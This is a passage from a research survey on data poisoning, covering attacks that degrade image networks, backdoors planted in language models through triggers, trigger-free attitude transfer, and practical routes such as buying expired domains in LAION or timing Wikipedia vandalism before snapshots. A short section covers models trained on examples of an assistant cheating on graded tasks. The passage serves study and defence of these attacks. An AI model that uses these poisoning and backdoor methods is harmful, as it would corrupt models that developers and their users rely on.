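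Random labels are a weak test of poisoning because they favour no particular wrong answer. Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured one wrong class, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until that class became almost as common as the right one, then fell. An attacker who chooses the labels can reach that point with far fewer wrong labels. If the training data includes a second copy of every picture of a 3, labelled "8", the two labels are equally common, so one consistent wrong label per picture can do more harm than a hundred random ones.

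Even so, half of those training examples would be poison. An attacker who supplies 3% of the data can't outnumber the correct labels, so they have to design examples that each affect training far more than an ordinary example does.

### Predicting the result of retraining

Designing such examples is hard because the attacker never touches the finished network. Changing a training image changes the parameters that training produces, and only those parameters determine the test errors. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* writes this as one optimisation problem inside another:

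$$\max_{D_p}\ L(D_{\text{val}},\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(D_{\text{train}}\cup D_p,\theta)$$

The defender trains on the clean data $D_{\text{train}}$ and the poison $D_p$ together and ends up with parameters $\theta^*$. The attacker wants the poison that gives those parameters the highest loss on separate clean examples, $D_{\text{val}}$. To improve the poison by following slopes, the attacker needs

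$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_p}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial D_p}$$

The first factor is easy to compute, but the second is hard because it measures how the final parameters, after thousands of training steps, would change if one pixel of one training image changed. Evasion attacks avoid this problem because they hold the parameters fixed.

Researchers can calculate the second factor exactly for some simple models but have to approximate it for deep networks. Many earlier attacks made poisoned examples one at a time, which is too slow for large datasets. The 2022 attack used a second network to produce tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once, and it accounted for how the slopes change.

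Its effect was still modest, as Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) report in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. With three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, a small network's accuracy on MNIST fell by 1.11 percentage points, to 98.02%, and ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.54 points, to 89.41%. Both networks' error rates slightly more than doubled, but the networks remained usable, unlike SpamBayes after a dictionary attack with 1% poison. The attacker in these tests also had the advantage of knowing the training data, the network's design and the training procedure.

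Lu and colleagues then checked whether much worse parameters existed nearby. They changed the MNIST network's parameters directly, without poison, choosing the change to do as much damage as possible. The 2022 poison had moved the parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct change of at most 50% lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, and one of up to 100% lowered it by 86.15 points, which left the network barely better than guessing. As with changes to pixels, the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

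Overwriting a network's parameters is not a practical attack, because anyone who can do it has no need to poison the data. But the result rules out one explanation for the small drops in accuracy, that all networks with similar parameters work well. Parameters that made the network perform very badly were closer to the original ones than those the poison had produced, and the poison had failed to steer training towards them.

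### Starting from a bad network

Lu and colleagues' own attack, Gradient Canceling, works backwards. It starts with a set of bad parameters, found by the direct method, and looks for poison that would make training settle there. Gradient descent comes to rest where the average slope is zero. At bad parameters the clean data produce a strong slope back towards better ones, and the poison has to cancel it:

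$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\varepsilon\,g_{\text{poison}}(\theta)=0$$

Each $g$ is an average slope over one set of examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, the average slope from the poisoned images has to be 33 times as large as the one from the clean images and point the opposite way. Because $\theta$ stays fixed, the attacker can look for poisoned images that meet this condition without simulating any training. Lu and colleagues then retrained each network from scratch to measure the poison's effect.

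The table compares the attacks at 3% poison. The last column gives the damage at the bad parameters used as Gradient Canceling's target. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Drop, 2022 attack | Drop, Gradient Canceling | Drop at target parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 21.69 |
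| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 24.77 |

Gradient Canceling lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.77 points with only 0.8% poison, more than twice the drop that the 2022 attack caused with almost four times as much poison. Lu and colleagues concluded that existing attacks were "under-optimized".

Adding more poison made little difference. On CIFAR-10, using as many poisoned images as clean ones raised the accuracy drop only from 13.73 to 18.33 points. The attack was aiming for parameters that would lower accuracy by 21.69 points, so it had little room to do worse, and the small increase may not show that the model resists poisoning. A more damaging target might have allowed a larger drop, although Lu and colleagues also prove that some targets can't be reached below a certain poison rate.

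Some of the damage came from images that no camera could produce. When the group restricted the poisoned MNIST images to the range of values in the clean data, the accuracy drop at 3% poisoning shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points. Adding a defence that discards unusual training examples reduced it to 4.36, still about four times the drop that the 2022 attack caused with no defence. Restricting the range would probably reduce the CIFAR-10 figure too.

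*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) returned to the original problem and computed the difficult second factor through the whole training run. In each round, the attack trains a new network from random parameters on reshuffled data that includes the current poison. It then calculates how each poisoned image affected the loss on clean validation images and adjusts the poison to raise that loss. The paper reports that this outperforms Lu and colleagues' attack by an order of magnitude. The poisoned network was no more accurate than a single-layer network trained on random image features.

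The comparison can't refer to the 13.73 points in the table, since ten times that would be more than 100 points. Gradient Canceling must have done much less damage in the newer tests than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. An attack that works well against one training set-up can evidently do poorly against another, so a small drop in accuracy under any single attack is weak evidence that a network is safe.

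### Gibberish in the pretraining data

Training a new language model for every adjustment to the poison would take an enormous amount of compute, so the best measurements of overall damage to language models come from cruder poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text and inserted poison that was either strings of random characters or French translations of English documents. Every poisoned passage followed a user message containing an unusual character repeated ten times.

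Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same design, training schedule and total number of tokens. Halder and colleagues compared the twins' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean documents that neither had seen. If $P$ is perplexity and $\varepsilon$ is the poison's share of all training tokens, the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

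This is a straight line on logarithmic scales, with slope $a$ and a height set by $C$. The slope determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Halving the poison cuts the damage by 29% if $a$ is 0.5, by half if $a$ is 1, and by 65% if $a$ is 1.5.

Both the slope and the height changed during training. According to Halder and colleagues, the slope started near 1 in smaller models and then fell, while in larger ones it rose above 1. At the end of their full training budgets, larger models had steeper slopes and greater heights.

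A greater height means more damage, but a steeper slope means less, because poison rates are below 1. The two changes together therefore don't show that larger models are more fragile. As an invented example, suppose a small model has $C=1$ and $a=0.8$, and a large one has $C=3$ and $a=1.2$.

| Poison rate | Added perplexity, small model | Added perplexity, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
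| 10% | 15.8% | 18.9% |

The large model does better at 1% and worse at 10%. The lines cross at

$$\varepsilon^*=\left(\frac{C_{\text{small}}}{C_{\text{large}}}\right)^{1/(a_{\text{large}}-a_{\text{small}})}$$

which is about 6.4% here. If the large model's $C$ were 30 instead of 3, the crossing would move down to 0.02%, and the large model would do worse at almost any rate worth studying. Halder and colleagues plot their fitted values without listing them, and the direction of the two trends alone does not show which models suffer less at a rate like 1%. If the power laws held at ever lower rates, the model with the steeper slope would eventually come out ahead. But Halder and colleagues expect the exponent to change when there is very little poison.

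Model size is also hard to separate from training length in this comparison. The smallest model trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion, about twice what the study's formula gives for a model of that size. Since the slope and height change during training, some of the apparent effect of size could come from longer training.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found a clearer pattern by measuring harmful behaviour rather than perplexity. Across 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned data during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. But a model can learn harmful behaviour without getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so this result does not settle the question about perplexity.

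In Halder and colleagues' experiment, the repeated character marks every poisoned passage, so a model can learn to predict gibberish only after that character. Unmarked gibberish might do more harm to its predictions on ordinary text. The equal token budgets, however, may exaggerate the harm from poison. A model with 5% poison trains on 5% less clean text than its unpoisoned counterpart, and some of its extra perplexity may come from that loss.

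The poison rates were also higher than in backdoor experiments, because these experiments aimed to degrade the whole model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### When toxic text helps

Developers often filter insults and hate speech out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this is always wise by training versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on mixtures with different shares of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output after pretraining, but their toxicity was also easier to remove.

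The proposed explanation resembles the superposition account of adversarial examples. With more toxic text in training, the model's internal direction for toxicity became less entangled with other features. Correction methods such as inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activations as it generates text, could then reduce toxicity with less damage to the model's other abilities. On two toxicity benchmarks, models trained on toxic data and then corrected had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability.

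This is evidence against judging training data by how unpleasant it is, but it is weak evidence about poisoning, because nobody had chosen the toxic text to do as much harm as possible and the benefit appeared only after the correction step. False statements could also affect a model differently. Toxic text is often recognisable from its wording, which helps a model represent it separately, whereas a false date or dosage can look exactly like a correct one.

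### Resistant networks or weak attacks

A failed poisoning attack, like a failed evasion attack, does not prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack might have succeeded. The damage researchers measure is therefore only a lower bound on the damage possible at a given poison rate.

The evidence that models resist random corruption is strong. Rolnick and colleagues' networks learned from data in which wrong labels vastly outnumbered correct ones, and a simple count of the labels shows why they could. For optimised poison, the evidence suggests that the limited harm is due more to weak attacks than to resistant models. A better attack raised the measured accuracy drop for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 5.54 to 13.73 points at the same poison rate, and the 2025 attack improved on that method again.

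In Lu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, 3% poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 22.97 points and that of the small image network by 9.55. However, the attack's target parameters were also far worse for the linear classifier, and would have lowered its accuracy by 70.87 points, compared with 24.78 for the network. The attack therefore achieved about 32% of the intended damage on the linear classifier and 39% on the network. ResNet-18 suffered 63% of the intended damage, though on different data. If deep networks were inherently much harder to steer with poison, these percentages should have been lower for them.

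An experiment could separate the two explanations by fixing the poison rate, for example at 1%, and increasing the attacker's effort. Researchers would first try the attack on a linear classifier, where strong attacks are known, to check that it causes most of the possible damage. They would then run it on increasingly large networks, starting from many sets of poison, until more computation no longer increased the damage. Every poisoned image would have to stay within the normal range of pixel values, and the final test would use newly trained networks that were not used to develop the attack.

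If all the runs levelled off at about the same small drop, and larger networks levelled off at an even smaller one, that would be good evidence of resistance. Mądry and colleagues ran a similar check for evasion by repeating attacks from random starts. If the damage kept growing with the attacker's effort, the small drops in earlier papers would mostly reflect how much computing power the attackers had used. This experiment is feasible with small image networks. For the largest model in Halder and colleagues' study, 100 rounds of adjusting the poison would require 100 pretraining runs, or about four trillion tokens, for a single attack.

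## Poisoning experiments that plant a hidden trigger or a single behaviour

Poisoned data can lower a network's accuracy on everything only if its effect outweighs that of nearly all the clean training data. A backdoor is much easier to plant, because clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger and so don't counteract what the network learns about it from the poison. Networks that lose little overall accuracy to poison can still learn a backdoor from a tiny amount of it.

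Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that reads traffic signs. They imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train the network and accepts it if it scores well on the customer's own test images. The dishonest company trains the network to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign has a trigger on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%, so the customer's test would have missed the backdoor. The backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the network did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

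The attacker in this experiment controlled the whole training process. Someone who can only slip examples into the data has less power, and the practical question is how many examples they need.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues measured this for language models by pretraining 72 of them from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number of documents.

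The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

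The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the proportion of poisoned data, and 250 documents were only just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without showing up in these results, but not by a factor of 22, which is how much the training data differs.

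The timing supports the same conclusion. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared after a model had trained on roughly the same number of them, regardless of the model's size or the amount of clean text in between.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and continued training it with poisoned examples mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Copies of Pythia from about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through training each learned the backdoor within four batches made up entirely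 of poisoned examples.

Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made them less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in a single update.

The poisoned Pythia's scores on eight standard benchmarks differed from the original's by at most one percentage point.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The group trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results gives about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest, though the group warns that other formulas would fit about as well. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the German backdoor, passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. That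 is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. Cutting it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. The number is therefore nearly constant across different amounts of clean data only when the training settings stay the same.

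### How backdoors fade

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In one test, Pythia was trained on five batches of poison near the end of a 143,000-batch training run. The attack's success then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount. The clean text first made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off too, but this false triggering disappeared much faster than the backdoor did.

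How quickly the backdoors faded also varied with how poisoned and clean data alternated. Three mixtures produced almost perfect backdoors, which then faded at different speeds and in no clear order. In the Llama experiments, where all the poisoned data came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate for Pythia close to zero. This is encouraging if safety training covers the planted behaviour, but a developer who has never thought of that behaviour may not train against it.

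The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far bigger. None of the poisoned models went through the full series of training stages that turns a pretrained model into a product.

### A harder behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

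The backdoor survived. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command. Against the largest agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that ordinary requests can contain, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string inserted into unrelated tasks. Without a trigger, at most 0.06% of responses contained the command. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

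This took far more poison than the gibberish backdoor, since 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 short documents. In one training run with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues tested. A complicated behaviour that has to survive further training apparently needs much more poison than a simple one that doesn't. But Hu and colleagues kept the size of the corpus fixed, so lowering the poisoning rate also lowered the number of poisoned documents, and their results can't show which of the two mattered.

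### An attitude with no trigger

Some targeted attacks don't use a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a general fondness for a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They told a "teacher" model to love the target and had it write brief answers to everyday instructions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

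GPT-4.1 still picked up the attitude. After training on answers from a pro-Catholic teacher model, with a random tenth of the data removed, it named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of tests. When another model had first reworded all the answers, the figure was still 44%. Nobody has worked out exactly what in the data carries the attitude.

The effect of this attack depended on the proportion of poisoned answers rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers affected Gemma 3, an open model from Google, about as much as a mixture of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, which was also 40% poisoned.

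The results probably differ from those of the 250-document study because the planted attitude has no trigger. Each clean answer to an ordinary question trains the model to respond without that attitude, so adding clean answers weakens the poison's effect. Adding clean examples doesn't weaken a backdoor in this way, because they don't contain the trigger.

There is much less evidence for this than for the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters for backdoors. Draganov and colleagues only doubled the dataset, for one target and one student model, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data a hundredfold. The kind of question also made a large difference, even when the number and rate of poisoned answers were the same. With two datasets that each had 5,000 poisoned answers and no clean ones, very open-ended questions led Gemma to name Catholicism more than 50%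 of the time, and moderately open-ended ones less than 20%.

### Clean data that make poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where clean data make the backdoor work. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions in English.

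The copy never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. But when the researchers added 100,000 number lists that a model without the German instruction had written for other users, the copy answered in German for 72.0% of the questions that mentioned Michael. It still answered everyone else in English.

The group ruled out longer training as the reason by training a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. That model gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, still with no clean ones, produced a German rate of at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

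The effect appeared only when the clean data resembled the poison. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. Removing the names from the prompts also eliminated the effect.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the likely cause. Clarke and colleagues took a small network already trained to recognise MNIST digits and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label "7", along with 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. A network can fit all of this data by learning to answer "7" either when the patch is present or when the digit has the shape of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

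To find out whether the network had learned the shape or the patch, the researchers put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled training pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%, because the new pictures ruled out the explanation based on shape and left only the patch. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure from 9.8% to 6.2%, because those pictures gave no evidence for either explanation.

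However, the network almost always called a patched 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 a "7" even before the dilution, and it still did afterwards. The clean data spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

### A regression model of dilution

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. In the German experiment, let $t$ be how strongly the model links German to the task of continuing number lists, and $g$ how strongly it links German to the name Michael. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ closely matching clean examples, training amounts to minimising

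$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+n_c\,t^2+a\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

The poisoned examples contain both the task and the name, so the first term only requires the two links to add up to 1. The clean examples contain the task without any German influence, so the second term counts any link between German and the task as an error. The last two terms are penalties for moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task is much more prominent in an example than a single name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change. The penalty $a$ is therefore much smaller than $c$.

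At the minimum, the two links have the ratio

$$\frac{g}{t}=\frac{a+n_c}{c}$$

The group used $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ as an illustration. Without clean data, the link to the name is then only a thirtieth as strong as the link to the task. With 100,000 clean examples it is 67 times as strong. An ordinary question can mention Michael but doesn't ask for number lists, so only $g$ affects the answer:

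$$g=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

For 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples, close to the measured 0% and 72%. This match is weak evidence because the researchers chose the constants. The formula also requires a minimum amount of poison, however much clean data there is. That is stronger evidence, since Qwen needed about 500 poisoned lists in the experiments.

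Some of the formula's predictions are also wrong. For a dataset of fixed size with closely matching clean data, it predicts a peak at 50% poison instead of 30%, although a looser match would lower the peak. It also predicts that $g$ stays below about 3% when there are no clean examples, yet a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The training algorithm matters too. The German backdoor never appeared with plain gradient descent, which is simpler than the method used to train most language models.

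Applying this formula to other experiments is speculative, but it suggests how all three results could be true. Pretraining data contain a vast amount of ordinary text without the trigger. When $n_c$ is that large, the last fraction almost vanishes and $g$ depends only on the count, $n_p$, as in the 250-document study. If there is no trigger, $g$ drops out of the problem and the best value of $t$ is

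$$t=\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c+a}$$

which is almost exactly the poison rate. Both of the mixtures that Draganov and colleagues compared give about 0.40.

### Dilution and harmful behaviour

The number lists depend on a hidden signal that passes between copies of the same model, but dilution can also strengthen poison that has no such signal. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird from a user called Michael, each answered with a name that went out of use after the nineteenth century. When they then asked general questions as Michael, 8.1% of the answers sounded like the nineteenth century. The figure was 71.9% when the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names. The researchers used a language model to classify the style and found it lenient, but it rarely classified answers to other users as nineteenth-century.

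A third experiment used examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks, together with an instruction that only passing the grading script matters. Developers sometimes add such an instruction on purpose, hoping that the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training data were honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%. These rates come from the worst point in each training run, but they are still a reason not to test a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone, because this poison does the least harm that way.

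### Are larger models easier to poison?

Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, which makes their study one of the cleanest comparisons of model sizes. With the more effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Draganov and colleagues tried to make three sizes of Gemma 3 express admiration for each of 30 public figures, and the attack worked for more of the figures as the model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

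The larger models in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also learned harmful behaviour more readily. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. In one of the eight model families, Gemma 2, the larger versions seemed less affected. The trend was less certain for the one backdoor in the study, which made models write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

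Earlier evidence on the effect of model size was mixed. The same paper describes experiments by Alexander Wan and colleagues on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Poison meant to make a model mistake negative reviews for positive ones worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and almost always on the other two. But poison meant to make a model useless at new tasks harmed the largest model least. Larger models may therefore learn a specific bad behaviour more easily but be somewhat more resistant to general damage, although three models are limited evidence.

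Some attacks fall in between and target one group of inputs, such as online comments about a particular religion. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 experiments that reversed some of a group's labels and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that group. In the strongest attack on comments, two thirds of the group's labels were wrong. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for four models that classify comments as toxic or not, ordered from smallest to largest.

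| Comments in the group | BERT Tiny | BERT Small | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Over 5,000 | 83.7 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 82.9 |

Model size made the biggest difference for the middle-sized groups. On one group of 314 comments, BERT Tiny lost 2 points and BERT Medium lost 82. Gupta and colleagues think a larger model has enough capacity to learn a separate rule for such a group, including a wrong one, while a small model applies what it learned from similar comments elsewhere. Poisoning did little harm on the smallest groups, even though most of their labels were wrong, while the largest groups contained enough poison to cause errors in every model.

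The pattern was weaker on photographs of faces. Three networks of different sizes lost between 19 and 22 points on middle-sized groups, and the medium-sized network lost the most. In the 250-document study, model size had no visible effect, perhaps because gibberish is easy enough for even the smallest model to learn. Overall, the evidence suggests that larger models are more susceptible to targeted poisoning, but it comes mostly from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

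### Some targets are much harder than others

Researchers usually report the average success rate of attacks on single test images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined how results vary between individual attacks. They took 100 pictures of planes from the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to get each one labelled as each of the other nine classes, making 900 attacks. They slightly altered 1% of the training images and kept the labels correct. The attacker knew the training data, the network's design and the training method.

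The attacks had an average success rate of 78.94% over eight newly trained networks. But 58.67% of them worked on all eight, and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

Training on clean data can help identify which images are vulnerable to poisoning. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks without poison and recorded how often they labelled each test image correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the images of planes that networks classified most reliably, and 93.83% of the time on those they classified least reliably. The second figure may be inflated, because networks sometimes give the attacker's label even without poison. For this reason, the group removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label from a later analysis.

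The gap between reliable and unreliable images can grow when there is less poison. At a 1% poison rate, attacks on pictures of dogs succeeded more than 96% of the time for both groups. At 0.1%, they succeeded 26.3% of the time on reliable images and 66.2% on unreliable ones. The method failed on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where the least reliable images were sometimes the hardest to attack. The researchers attribute this to the networks having too few pictures of each class to learn from.

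### The experiments side by side

The table shows why no single poison rate separates safe datasets from unsafe ones. In the row for Hu and colleagues, success means that at least one of 32 attempts worked.

| Study | Aim | Model | Poison count | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | 0.0035% to 0.00016% | Worked at every size; 100 documents failed |
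| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | German after a trigger | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 examples | 9% to 0.05% | Over 80% success at every dataset size |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 92.7% or 10.5%, depending on the trigger |
| Draganov and colleagues | A favourable attitude, no trigger | Gemma 3 | 2,000 or 4,000 answers | 40% | About the same effect for both counts |
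| Clarke and colleagues, number lists | German for one user name | 8 billion parameters | 5,000 lists | 100% or 4.8% | 0% undiluted, 72.0% diluted |
| Clarke and colleagues, digits | "7" for any digit with a patch | Small image network | 500 pictures | 20% or 4.3% | 9.8% undiluted, 60.5% diluted |
| *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* | Harmful, biased or insecure answers | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 25 to 100 examples | 0.5% to 2% | Larger models generally learned more of it |
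| Gupta and colleagues, comments | Errors on one group | Four small language models | Varies with the group | Two thirds of the group | Size mattered most for middle-sized groups |
| Xu and colleagues | One wrong label for one image | ResNet-18 | 500 pictures | 1% | 78.94% on average, very uneven |

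## Tampering with public training data

In most of the poisoning experiments so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outsider would first have to get it there. An attacker could reach SpamBayes with a single email, but large models learn from billions of web pages, and an attacker usually can't know which of them a developer will collect and keep.

### Buying expired domains

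Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways around this problem. The first exploits how people share very large image datasets. LAION-400M is a list of 408 million web addresses with captions but no pictures, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. Some owners of those sites have stopped paying for their domain names, so an attacker can buy a name and put new pictures at the listed addresses, while the captions in the dataset stay the same.

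Expired domains accounted for 0.71% of LAION-400M, or about 2.9 million images. An attacker who bought the cheapest domains per image could control 0.01% of the dataset for about $60 a year:

$$408{,}000{,}000\times 0.0001=40{,}800\ \text{images}$$

That is 680 images per dollar. To test whether so few images could affect a model, the group replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of the dataset and used it to train a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. A similar attack made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

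People were also still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash with each image's address. A hash is a short code computed from the image file, and it changes if the file changes at all. After the group warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the group gave the most popular download program an option to check them. Checking hashes blocks the attack for anyone who uses the option, but it also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and recompress them. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first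 version of the paper had no hashes.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

In the second route, an attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Developers train on Wikipedia snapshots, which the site produced twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but if Wikipedia takes a snapshot first, the bad text stays in that snapshot permanently.

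The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach each one. If $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot and the previous one started at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, then

$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

For example, if the program reached an article six hours into the last snapshot, it should reach it about six hours into the next. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit, which left enough time for a snapshot to capture some malicious edits. The group estimated from past edits, without making any of its own, that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

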